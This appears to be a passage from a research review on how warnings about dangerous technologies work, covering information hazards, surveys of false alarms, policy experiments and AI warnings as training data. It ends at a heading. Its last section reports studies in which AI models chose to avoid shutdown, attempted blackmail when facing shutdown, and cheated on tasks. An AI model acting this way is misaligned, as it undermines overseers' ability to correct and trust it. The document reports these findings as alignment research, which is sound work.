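Some readers of a warning want to cause the harm it describes. In 2001 journalists in Kabul obtained a computer that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. It contained a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

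The remark is unusually direct evidence, since its writer had no reason to expect outsiders to read it. But it is a single remark by a man trying to interest his colleagues in a project. Al-Qaeda had reportedly sought nuclear material earlier in the 1990s, so the public alarm may have redirected an existing interest in weapons of mass destruction more than it created one. The resulting effort was small and produced no attack, while the same alarm led governments to spend more on defences. The memo is good evidence that warnings attracted al-Qaeda's attention, but not that they raised the risk overall.

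The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An *information hazard* is a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. He distinguished several types. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a weapon's design. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out which of many publicly known facts matter. Al-Qaeda's memo describes an attention hazard. Turner's withheld paper on plutonium posed an idea hazard, and so did the fact that atomic bombs were feasible. Ord considers that fact one of the war's most important secrets because governments had been reluctant to spend heavily on something that might never work.

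Trying to conceal information can also create an attention hazard. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the bomb project, partly to mark which facts scientists could now discuss. Officials had meant to leave out a sentence about a problem that can shut down reactors, but it appeared in the first edition, and they removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

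Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it leaves out the mistaken fear that Germany was close to a bomb, which did as much as any true fact to get the bomb built. The practical question for someone writing a warning is whether the people who could prevent the harm will learn more from it than the people who could cause it. That is easiest to answer when the danger is already well known or when nobody wants the outcome, as with a hole in the ozone layer, and hardest when the dangerous technology would also give its owners power.

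### Why the warnings failed

These failures had different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse. The Franck committee lacked access to anyone who both held power and was willing to reconsider. If publishing had been legal, it might have helped by letting the scientists appeal to the public. But publishing would have made things worse if the main problem was that the warning also advertised the technology. Frisch and Peierls eventually had excellent access to people in power, which is how their warning led to a weapons programme.

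The 1946 plans failed because of *rivals whom nobody could bind*. More readers or better arguments in America wouldn't have solved that problem. An agreement needed a way for each side to check on the other, and a sequence of steps that didn't require either side to disarm or open its territory first. The campaigners' plan tried to provide both, but the American and Soviet governments didn't trust each other enough to begin.

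Restraint in 1939 and in embryo editing broke down because one defector was enough. Most of the people involved had agreed to it, unlike in a contest between hostile states. But a pact can easily fail even when each member is likely to keep it. If six laboratories each have a 90% chance of keeping a pact, independently of one another, all six keep it 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If 300 laboratories each have a 99% chance, all of them keep it only 5% of the time. The moratorium before Asilomar had the advantage of involving few laboratories and only needing to last for months.

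A pact to keep a secret fails the first time someone breaks it, while a rule about conduct can survive a violation. After Joliot's group published the number of neutrons, no later agreement could make German physicists forget it. He Jiankui's experiment permanently affected the children involved, but it didn't make the next experiment much easier, and a court could punish him and a legislature could tighten the law.

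## What surveys of many past warnings show

Researchers survey many past warnings to learn how often they were right and how often anyone acted on them, but the results depend heavily on which cases the researchers chose. Estimates of the share of alarms that proved false range from under 5% to 42%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

### Preparing without feedback

People who work on AI risk are often preparing for something unfamiliar, years ahead, with little chance to learn from mistakes. In *Examples of early action on risks*, the research group AI Impacts asked whether earlier efforts of this kind had succeeded. A lack of successes would justify pessimism about AI safety only if those who tried had usually failed, not if few people had tried.

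For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa spent roughly half an hour on each of about 20 cases. He rated each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average. A case scored higher if people acted long before the threat was due (weight 20), if they got little feedback while working on the solution (10), and if the solution required a complex prediction (5). The other four criteria, with a combined weight of 9, were that the threat was new, that it was severe, that most scientists weren't concerned about it, and that the solution was useful for nothing else.

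Korzekwa didn't explain his weights, but the comparison with AI suggests why he gave feedback so much weight. Someone who can try a precaution, watch it fail and try again needs far less foresight than someone who gets one attempt.

He found no clear example of what he called a prescient action. Antibiotic resistance came closest among the new cases, scoring 7.11, because Alexander Fleming had warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin might breed resistant microbes. The two cases included for comparison, Szilard's efforts on nuclear weapons and the Asilomar conference, scored 7.24 and 5.70. The average was 5.6.

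These scores are too rough to rank the cases. Korzekwa also gave each case a low and a high estimate, and the high estimate was on average 80% larger than the low one, so a case scored at 5.6 might deserve anything from about 4 to 7.2. More than half of the cases could have outscored Szilard's at their high estimates. The scores measure how closely an effort resembled work on AI risk, not whether it succeeded. AI Impacts thought six cases deserved further study and described five: Fleming's warning, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a project to build encryption that quantum computers can't break, preparations for solar storms, and efforts to save the Cavendish banana from a fungus.

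The more useful result is that the cases lost as many points for having feedback as for starting late, an average of 1.35 each, even though feedback had half the weight. Even preparations that seemed to allow no practice allowed some. Officials preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and Swiss planners who fortified the Alps could see which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars.

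Korzekwa offered two readings. Feedback may be abundant almost everywhere, in which case people working on AI should expect some too. Or AI may be a rare exception, as argued by people who think there will be only one chance to get control of advanced AI right. The survey isn't enough to settle which reading is correct, and both could be partly true, since researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems without knowing whether the lessons will hold for much stronger ones. A third possibility is that people mostly prepare for dangers where they can see whether their work is helping. If so, the cases would show which problems attract effort but little about which ones can be solved.

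### Four false positives among 88 alleged ones

Critics of precaution worry that governments act on too many warnings that prove baseless. When the European Environment Agency prepared a volume of case studies in 2001, its editors invited industry to submit examples of false alarms and received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They compiled 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation and checked each against scientific reviews, preferring those by international bodies.

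They found four *regulatory false positives*, which they defined as cases where regulators acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity didn't pose that risk.

| Category in Hansen and Tickner | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
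| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin carried a warning label in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think the mechanism is irrelevant to humans. American regulators held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria, for years after studies suggested that irradiated food harmed animals. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have extra corn planted in case a blight returned. The blight returned but did much less damage than in 1970.

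The fourth case was the swine flu of 1976. In January twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 virus, and one died. By late March President Ford had asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One of the government's vaccine advisers had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. By some accounts, officials dismissed this idea during a break in a meeting because distribution would take too long. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the campaign stopped in December, when evidence linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

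The vaccine almost certainly didn't prevent a pandemic, because swine flu didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody. The forecast was therefore wrong rather than self-altering. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was a mistake given the evidence at the time, because every previous new flu strain had caused a major epidemic.

### Why 4 in 88 is not an error rate

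Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, the real dangers that governments failed to act on. Their count doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the 88 cases aren't a sample of all warnings, or even of all regulations. Most came from a handful of books about exaggerated scares. Such books would rarely include a regulation that everybody accepted or a warning that everybody ignored.

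The definition also leaves out many false warnings. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine for their children, but it doesn't count as a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of whether governments regulate too much, but someone who wants to know how far to trust warnings would count it.

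The false-positive rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Four in 88 is 4.5%. If we count only the 28 real risks and the 4 false positives, the rate is one in eight. If we also add the 11 unregulated alarms and suppose they were all baseless, it is 15 in 43, or 35%. That supposition is too harsh, since one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. None of these figures is the error rate of warnings in general, but they vary so widely that the 4.5% deserves little weight.

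The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized the categories used in an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox thought the question was excellent, but he objected that the reviewers had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real without showing any harm. For example, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. A nonexistent risk can pass as real by such criteria, which might explain why the reviewers found so few false positives.

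The 2013 table gives this objection some support, since it puts the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate in the same category as global warming. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but say that the large number of cases makes them confident in the main result. A large number protects against scattered mistakes, but not against a lenient standard applied to every case, which is what Cox alleges.

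### How true warnings differed from false ones

The sociologist Mazur (2004), in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, started from public alarms instead of complaints about regulation. He took his cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. Lawless's team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about technology alarmed the public, and had studied 45 of them in detail. Mazur selected 31 that concerned health between 1948 and 1971, long enough ago for scientists to have settled many of the arguments. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) false.

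A review of the book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, describes how true warnings differed from false alarms. Warnings were more than twice as likely to be true if the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if it came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own rather than during a run of other scares. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had worked hard to promote were true about as often as those that got routine coverage.

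With 31 cases, these patterns are tentative. The cases weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, 18 in 31 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 41% to 74%. The most famous warning of the period, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), also fit neither pattern. It described the harm that pesticides such as DDT did to wildlife. Carson wrote it as a journalist and citizen, and her readers had just lived through two other alarms, a true one over the drug thalidomide and one over weedkiller on cranberries that Resources calls false.

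The cranberry scare shows how much these counts depend on who classifies the cases. Hansen and Tickner also include it among their 88 cases, and they classify it as unresolved. If careful researchers can't agree about cranberries more than forty years later, we shouldn't expect agreement soon after the event on which AI warnings were right.

Mazur's hallmarks help a reader decide which warnings to believe, but they don't show which ones changed anything. People can take a very long time to respond to a true warning.

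### How long action took

The European Environment Agency's two volumes are the main record of such delays. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which sums up the 2001 volume, the gap between identifying a problem and acting effectively on it was certainly years or decades in many of the case studies, and more than a century in some. Three examples from the two volumes give an idea of the scale:

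- *Smoking.* More than 40 years of research and argument, from the 1940s to the 1980s, passed before governments applied what scientists knew about lung cancer.
- *Leaded petrol.* Senior public health scientists raised the alarm in 1925. The industry then kept a near-monopoly on research into the subject until the 1970s, some 45 years later.
- *Antibiotics in farm animals.* In 1967 a British expert group, the Swann Committee, raised the danger that their routine use would breed resistance. Nobody followed up its concerns until the 1990s, at least 23 years later.

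The third example concerns antibiotic resistance, the new case that AI Impacts scored highest. A Nobel laureate warned about it early, and an official committee later gave specific warnings about farming, but the committee's work had little visible effect for a generation.

Often the necessary information existed, but it didn't reach the decision-makers or they discounted it. In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, David Gee puts much of the blame on companies that defended profitable products. He also blames scientists who demanded as much proof as they would for a scientific claim when a policy needed less. By his count, authorities took precautionary action in only 5 of 34 case studies, including France's 1984 ban on a toxic paint used on boats.

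Regulators responded quickly in a few cases, those of DES, a synthetic hormone given to pregnant women; vinyl chloride, used to make plastics; and the pesticide DBCP. In each case, doctors or the victims themselves had noticed four to seven people with very rare cancers or, for DBCP, reduced sperm counts. A handful of identifiable victims could prompt quick action even where decades of analysis had sometimes failed to, which supports the rival explanation that events force the response.

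Critics of collections like this usually object that the editors chose cases for being prominent or instructive, so the cases are unreliable evidence of how regulators normally behave. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) openly describes how its editors chose cases, with advice from the agency's scientific committee and from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy whose aims include bringing findings about health hazards to people in power. The editors also picked authors who had already studied the subjects extensively, many of whom had been closely involved in them. The agency replies that its authors were respected experts who answered a common set of questions, and that other specialists reviewed the chapters. Those safeguards should make each history more accurate, but they can't make the collection representative.

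Hindsight also accounts for part of the delays. A historian who knows that asbestos kills can look back for the first person who suspected it and measure the delay from 1898. Officials at the time also heard warnings that turned out to be wrong, and they couldn't yet tell which ones were right. For smoking and leaded petrol, that uncertainty stopped being a valid excuse well before governments acted.

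### The warnings that nobody lists

A list of notorious cases can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose experts publish 200 correct warnings, and governments heed 120 in time and ignore 80. The ignored warnings lead to deaths, lawsuits and inquiries, so historians remember three-quarters of them, or 60. Prevented harms leave little to write about, so historians remember only a tenth of the heeded warnings, or 12. Governments ignored 83% of the 72 warnings that historians remember, but only 40% of all 200. By the agency's own count, 29 of 34 cases, or 85%, had no precautionary action. A proportion that high could arise whether governments ignore most correct warnings or heed most of them.

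Collections of famous successes have the opposite bias. The journal Choice, quoted by the publisher of Mazur's book, says that no comparable study exists of warnings that nobody hyped or heeded and that later proved true. The agency's volumes partly fill that gap, but they cover only dangers that eventually became notorious.

A survey designed to find early action can still miss the earliest cases. AI Impacts gave the campaign against leaded petrol one of its lowest scores, 3.74, because it examined the geochemist Clair Patterson, who was fighting a harm that already existed. It did not list the scientists who had objected in 1925, when the product was new, although they would have matched its criteria much better.

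A fairer survey would start with warnings recorded before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every technological danger that one journal discussed in 1960, and trace what happened to each. Lawless came closest with his 200 episodes, but all had already reached the newspapers and worried the public, so his list left out analyses that went unread, whether they were right or wrong.

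## Experiments on whether published analysis changes readers and decisions

Randomised experiments give better evidence of what writing changes than a list of past warnings, because even a perfectly fair list couldn't show what would have happened without the warnings. Researchers choose at random who receives a piece of writing, so the two groups should be much alike, and a later difference between them is probably due to the writing. Researchers have run such experiments with mayors and newspaper readers. More recently, they have varied the text that companies use to train AI systems, because it now includes warnings about AI.

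### Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with Brazilian mayors. They are unusually good subjects because each of the country's 5,570 municipalities has an elected mayor with real power over local policy. The researchers worked with a national association of municipalities that held a convention for mayors in 2016. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session and did not invite another 937. A presenter described trials showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and each mayor who attended took home a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local tax officials whether their municipality sent such letters.

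In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities used reminder letters. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, a large effect for 45 minutes, but only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. If the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away, inviting a mayor raised the probability by about 4 points (0.379 × 10), and the 881 invitations led roughly 33 more municipalities to use the letters.

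A separate experiment, with 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities, tested whether research findings change what officials believe before they make a decision. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise local test scores, and could then bid for the results of a real evaluation, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, and moved further if the study was large, though about a quarter didn't move at all. Hjort and colleagues measured these beliefs only minutes later, so the experiment can't show how long the changes lasted.

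The session may have worked because mayors learned that reminder letters existed, or because it reminded them that they ought to collect more tax. The second explanation seems less likely, because the session didn't increase the use of financial incentives for paying, another common tax policy. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a plain recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well. The experiment had no group that could rule this out, so it can't show whether the research itself influenced the mayors.

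The result refutes the claim that politicians never act on research, but it is weaker evidence that they would act on warnings. The mayors could adopt the letters on their own authority and at little cost, trials had already measured the benefit, and the advice came from an organisation they belonged to. Someone warning about a technology that doesn't exist yet can't cite trials, and the official who reads the warning usually can't act alone.

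### American cities that ran their own trials

Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to government services. Most trials tested a new version of a letter or email, such as a simpler notice asking drivers to pay overdue fines. On average, the new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 15%. The cities' own staff had helped to produce this evidence, so ignorance of it can't explain what happened afterwards.

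For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos later contacted every department involved and found that cities had gone on to use the tested version in 20 of the 73 cases (27%). Cities were only slightly more likely to keep versions that had clearly worked (30%) than those that had seemed to make things worse (25%). They kept 38% of the third of versions with the largest effects and 17% of the third with the smallest, but with so few trials that gap could be due to chance.

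Whether the city already sent a message of that kind mattered far more. If it did, and the trial had only changed the wording, the city kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%). If the trial had introduced a completely new message, the city kept it in 6 of 52 cases (12%). Academics and staff of such units had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. An existing letter already has a budget, a schedule and someone assigned to send it, so an improved wording goes out automatically once someone has typed it in. After a trial of a new letter, the city usually sent nothing. The cost of paper and postage doesn't explain the gap, because it was similar for email. Nobody assigned old and new messages at random, though, so this part of the study isn't an experiment, and departments with established letters may differ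 in ways the researchers couldn't see. However, the researchers found the same gap between messages within a single city.

They also asked city employees what would most help them adopt a successful version. Having decision-makers give it more priority ranked near the top, and stronger evidence ranked near the bottom.

A rate of 27% isn't unusual. In the other studies that DellaVigna and colleagues list, adoption ranged from zero to 54%. The zero was at ten sites of a car rental firm that could have profited from varying its prices, and the 54% was for policies that China tried in some regions before deciding on them nationally. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, they estimated that the research session had a larger effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some communication, although they say another model could also explain this.

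If inertia works the same way for rules about technology, a framework that amends a procedure officials already follow is much more likely to be adopted than one that needs a new office or a new law. The American ban on funding mirror life fits this pattern, since officials added it as a footnote to a policy they were already writing. But this is only one case, and evidence about parking fines may not apply to pathogens.

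Experiments that expose officials to AI don't necessarily test warnings. One study on DellaVigna and colleagues' list tested AI education on 301 Pakistani deputy ministers and measured their support for AI in policy. That support is an attitude rather than a decision, and most warnings aren't meant to increase it.

### Newspaper readers

Opinion articles resemble early analysis more than a training session does, because a stranger writes them to persuade whoever reads them. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, gave people one of several articles at random and compared their views with those of people who read none. The articles' topics included veterans' policy, a flat tax, Wall Street and Amtrak, the American passenger railway.

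One sample consisted of 3,571 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the other of 2,181 "elites", such as journalists and congressional staff. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* recalculates the effects from the original data and reports that the articles moved opinion by an average of 0.52 standard deviations in the first sample and 0.28 in the second. The effects of single articles ranged from 0.10 to 0.70. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average reader in the first sample agreed with the article more than about 70% of non-readers did, and the average elite reader more than about 61%.

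Coppock and colleagues also express the change as 10 to 20 percentage points, or roughly one extra supporter for every five to ten readers. About half the effect had gone after ten days, but little more had disappeared by day 30, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). The researchers estimate the cost at between 50 cents and $3 per mind changed.

Two of the three authors worked with the Cato Institute, a think tank with an interest in whether opinion articles work. The recalculation supports their conclusions, so this is a reason for care more than suspicion. A bigger weakness is that only 1,358 of the elite participants (62%) answered the follow-up survey, and those who did may have been more likely to remember the article. Everyone in the treatment groups also received an article as part of a study, whereas readers outside a study can skip it.

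Elites' opinions shifted about half as much as the general public's. Most early analysis is written for elites, who presumably know more about policy and have firmer views on it. Their opinions still shifted, though, on subjects they had surely argued about before. Fewer people have settled opinions about a technology in its first years, so an early article might well change their views more. That effect might also fade faster once other writers reply.

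In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White tried to measure the effect of the press outside a survey. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part, and small groups of these outlets published articles on an agreed subject in randomly chosen weeks. In the weeks with articles, people posted more about the policy area on Twitter. The extra posts over the week came to 62.7% of a normal day's number, or about 9% more discussion across the seven days. A government can ignore such discussion, although in Kingdon's account it helps get officials to notice a problem.

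The effect of years of reading is much harder to test. The best evidence comes from Merseyside, in north-west England, where people have boycotted The Sun since it printed false stories about the Hillsborough football disaster of 1989. The Sun was Britain's most widely read newspaper and strongly opposed the European Union. *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* compares how attitudes changed on Merseyside and in other northern counties over more than 30 years, and finds that the boycott made people less hostile to the EU. It compares changes rather than levels because Merseyside wasn't chosen at random and its economy and politics were unusual in other ways. If the result is right, sustained repetition had an effect that lasted for decades. Warnings about a technology might be repeated that much if there are many of them, but not if there is only one.

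### Whether AI warnings crowd out present harms

Critics of warnings about human extinction fear that people who worry about a future superintelligence will stop caring about biased software, fraud and surveillance. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version of this argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype distracts from the harm AI does today.

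In three survey experiments with about 10,800 participants, Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms, according to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

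This is good evidence against distraction in individual readers, but it can't settle whether institutions get distracted, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats as an open question. A reader can worry about a second risk without worrying less about the first, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings a year has to drop one to add another, and a foundation with a fixed budget has to make similar choices. The headline experiment didn't create that scarcity. It also measured people's concern right after they had read something, and didn't require them to do anything about AI.

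### Companies named in an audit

Companies decide much of what happens to a new technology, but researchers can rarely experiment on them. The nearest thing to an experiment is a comparison from 2018. That February, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* named three suppliers, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and showed that their products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The worst product had an error rate of about 35% for darker-skinned women and under 1% for lighter-skinned men.

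In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test about half a year after the first audit was published and added two companies it hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for this group was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, both higher than the rate of any of the three companies named earlier.

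Companies probably do fix errors that the public can see, given how quickly the new versions came. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak evidence for this. Nobody had measured those two in the first round, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The comparison also covers only five companies. Even if naming had no effect and the three named companies had been chosen at random, they would come out ahead of both others one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick three from five.

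In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to American police departments until there was a national law. The nationwide protests over the murder of George Floyd explain the timing far better than the audits do, though the audits had given campaigners and journalists exact error rates to cite. The companies had first responded to the audits by making their products more accurate, which many opponents of police use hadn't asked for.

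Audits of this sort measure a fault in a product already on sale, so they aren't early analysis in the strict sense. Anybody with the same photographs can check both the fault and the repair. By contrast, a company told that its next model might deceive its developers has no measurement to improve and faces no embarrassing comparison with a rival.

### Warnings as training data

Companies train language models on internet text that includes stories and research papers in which AI systems lie to people and seize power. Some researchers worry that training on such writing makes a model more likely to behave that way. If they are right, warnings about AI would be self-fulfilling prophecies in Merton's sense, even if no human believed them.

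*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four small language models from scratch. The researchers first trained each model on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, varying only what the text contained about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most writing about AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, lectures and film plots. In one model's documents, AI systems misbehaved in difficult situations, and in the other's they behaved well.

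The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with a choice of two actions. One action was *misaligned*, meaning that it served aims the developers hadn't intended, such as avoiding shutdown. Another AI model had written the questions from well-known texts on AI safety. One came from a passage in *AI 2027* about an AI that designs its own successor and has to choose whose goals to build into it. About two-thirds of the questions had a match among the artificial documents, but the rest, which came from a textbook, did not.

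| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

These results support the worry less than the paper's subtitle, *AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment*, suggests. Adding millions of documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by only six points, and only on questions that closely resembled those documents. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter took out general discussion of AI as well as villains like HAL 9000, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from losing the warnings. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions with no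 matching documents.

After this stage, companies train a model further on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers before releasing it. Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one with ordinary text. Even the model with bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But they did find lasting increases in misalignment when they added the bad documents in some other ways late in training.

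The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial ones, and could only answer questions, not carry out a plan. Each version took about 20,000 hours of processor time to train, so the researchers trained each only once and can't tell how much the results would vary by chance.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a partial replication on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. One copy of the model received 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another received the same number of bad ones, and a third received neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but had no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those in the original experiment, the three ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the copies given good and bad documents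 showed no consistent difference, and both behaved at least as well as the copy given neither. On tasks the models had to carry out, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI calls these early negative results and notes that the documents may have been too few or have come too late in training.

Two months later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported a more encouraging result from Anthropic. The team trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to follow, together with stories about admirable AI characters. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in a test where Claude learns that it is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. In related tests, the benefit of the documents about Claude's principles survived further training.

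Anthropic and OpenAI both trained models on documents about well-behaved AI but got very different results. The documents could explain the difference, because Anthropic's described Claude's own character in detail and gave reasons for its choices. The later training could also explain it, because Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour while OpenAI's had nothing to do with safety. The difference could also come from the tests themselves. Both companies were studying their own models.

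The press drew a stronger claim from Anthropic's work. *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) reports that the company believes fictional stories online caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues do think the model most likely learned what to expect of an AI from science fiction. Their evidence is that it behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, as if it then fell back on a stock character. But they added good stories and never removed the bad ones, and good stories might reduce blackmail even if bad ones hadn't caused it.

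The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, explains why it keeps publishing such scenarios in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argues that the later stages of training shape a model far more than the general text it learns from first. It cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks made it cheat more, until ordinary further training removed most of the effect. It also points out that one more story would add very little to the training data, and that companies could leave such text out if it turned out to be harmful.

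Tice and colleagues' experiment supports the argument that one author's writing is too small a part of the training data to matter much. The bad documents in the experiment came to about 5 billion tokens. A 10,000-word essay is about 13,000 tokens, so the documents equalled some 375,000 long essays, and they changed results by six percentage points on the most favourable questions.

The argument about later training is less secure. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post objected that a model may still fall back on characters from its early training in situations its later training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues came to think this largely explained the blackmail, because most of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, while the test involved acting with tools. Misbehaviour would also matter most in unfamiliar, high-stakes situations. Even so, it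 is up to the companies to fix the problem, because they choose the training data. In Tice and colleagues' small models, adding examples of good conduct helped more than filtering out text about AI, though OpenAI's results leave it unclear whether that would hold for larger models.

### From reminder letters to warnings

The officials in these trials could try a letter for a year and drop it if nobody paid. Early warnings usually ask for a bigger sacrifice, such as delaying a product or giving up a line of research, to prevent a harm that nobody has measured. Success with letters therefore doesn't carry over easily, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 officials hold estimates of some risk that are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, and a report raises every estimate by 5 points. If the precaution is worth taking at a 10% risk, the 25 officials who started between 5% and 10%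 now take it. If it is so disruptive that it makes sense only at 50%, nobody takes it, even though the report raised their estimates by the same amount.

The fact that cities adopted only 27% of nearly free improvements doesn't show that governments will adopt even fewer costly ones. City managers mostly let the new letters lapse because nobody senior cared about them. A credible warning of disaster might at least get a minister's attention, as Barry's book got a president's. But it might also meet industry opposition, which the reworded parking notices did not. DuPont fought limits on CFCs for more than a decade.

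These studies were also too short to detect the slow spread of ideas that Weiss described. Hjort and colleagues waited up to two years to measure effects, and DellaVigna and colleagues up to six, which is long for such research.

Brazil has thousands of mayors, enough for a randomised trial, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and an international treaty is negotiated only once. Researchers could still randomise an earlier step by briefing a random half of a large legislature on a particular AI risk, then comparing the two halves' questions, amendments and votes against their own party. Members talk to each other, so some of the briefing would reach the other half and make the effect look smaller than it was. But the trial would test whether a warning can get politicians to vote against their party despite the political risk.

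## AI scenarios and frameworks traced into company policy and law

Nobody can run a randomised experiment on AI laws, but anyone can compare the dates and wording of laws and company policies with what analysts had published earlier. The dates matter most, because a text can't have influenced a decision that people had already made. Shared wording is also good evidence, particularly if it is unusual.

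Ideas can also get from a text into a rule through people's careers, without being cited. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traces the October 2022 American restrictions on chip exports to a few people who had overlapped at a Washington think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and in the White House science office. But this kind of evidence can't separate the influence of the think tank's papers from that of the people, who would presumably have held the same views if they had published nothing.

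Citations are less reliable evidence of influence than they seem, because officials may add them for show after making a decision. A citation in a draft written before the decision is stronger evidence than one in a leaflet explaining it afterwards.

It seems fair to call a trace *strong* if the text came first, a distinctive feature of it reappears in the later document, and there is separate evidence that the drafters knew the text. A trace is *plausible* if the dates and content fit but the drafters could easily have got the idea elsewhere. It is *weak* if we know only that somebody read the text or that it came first. Even a strong trace shows only that the text shaped a document, and that document may not have changed what anyone did.

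### Frontier safety policies
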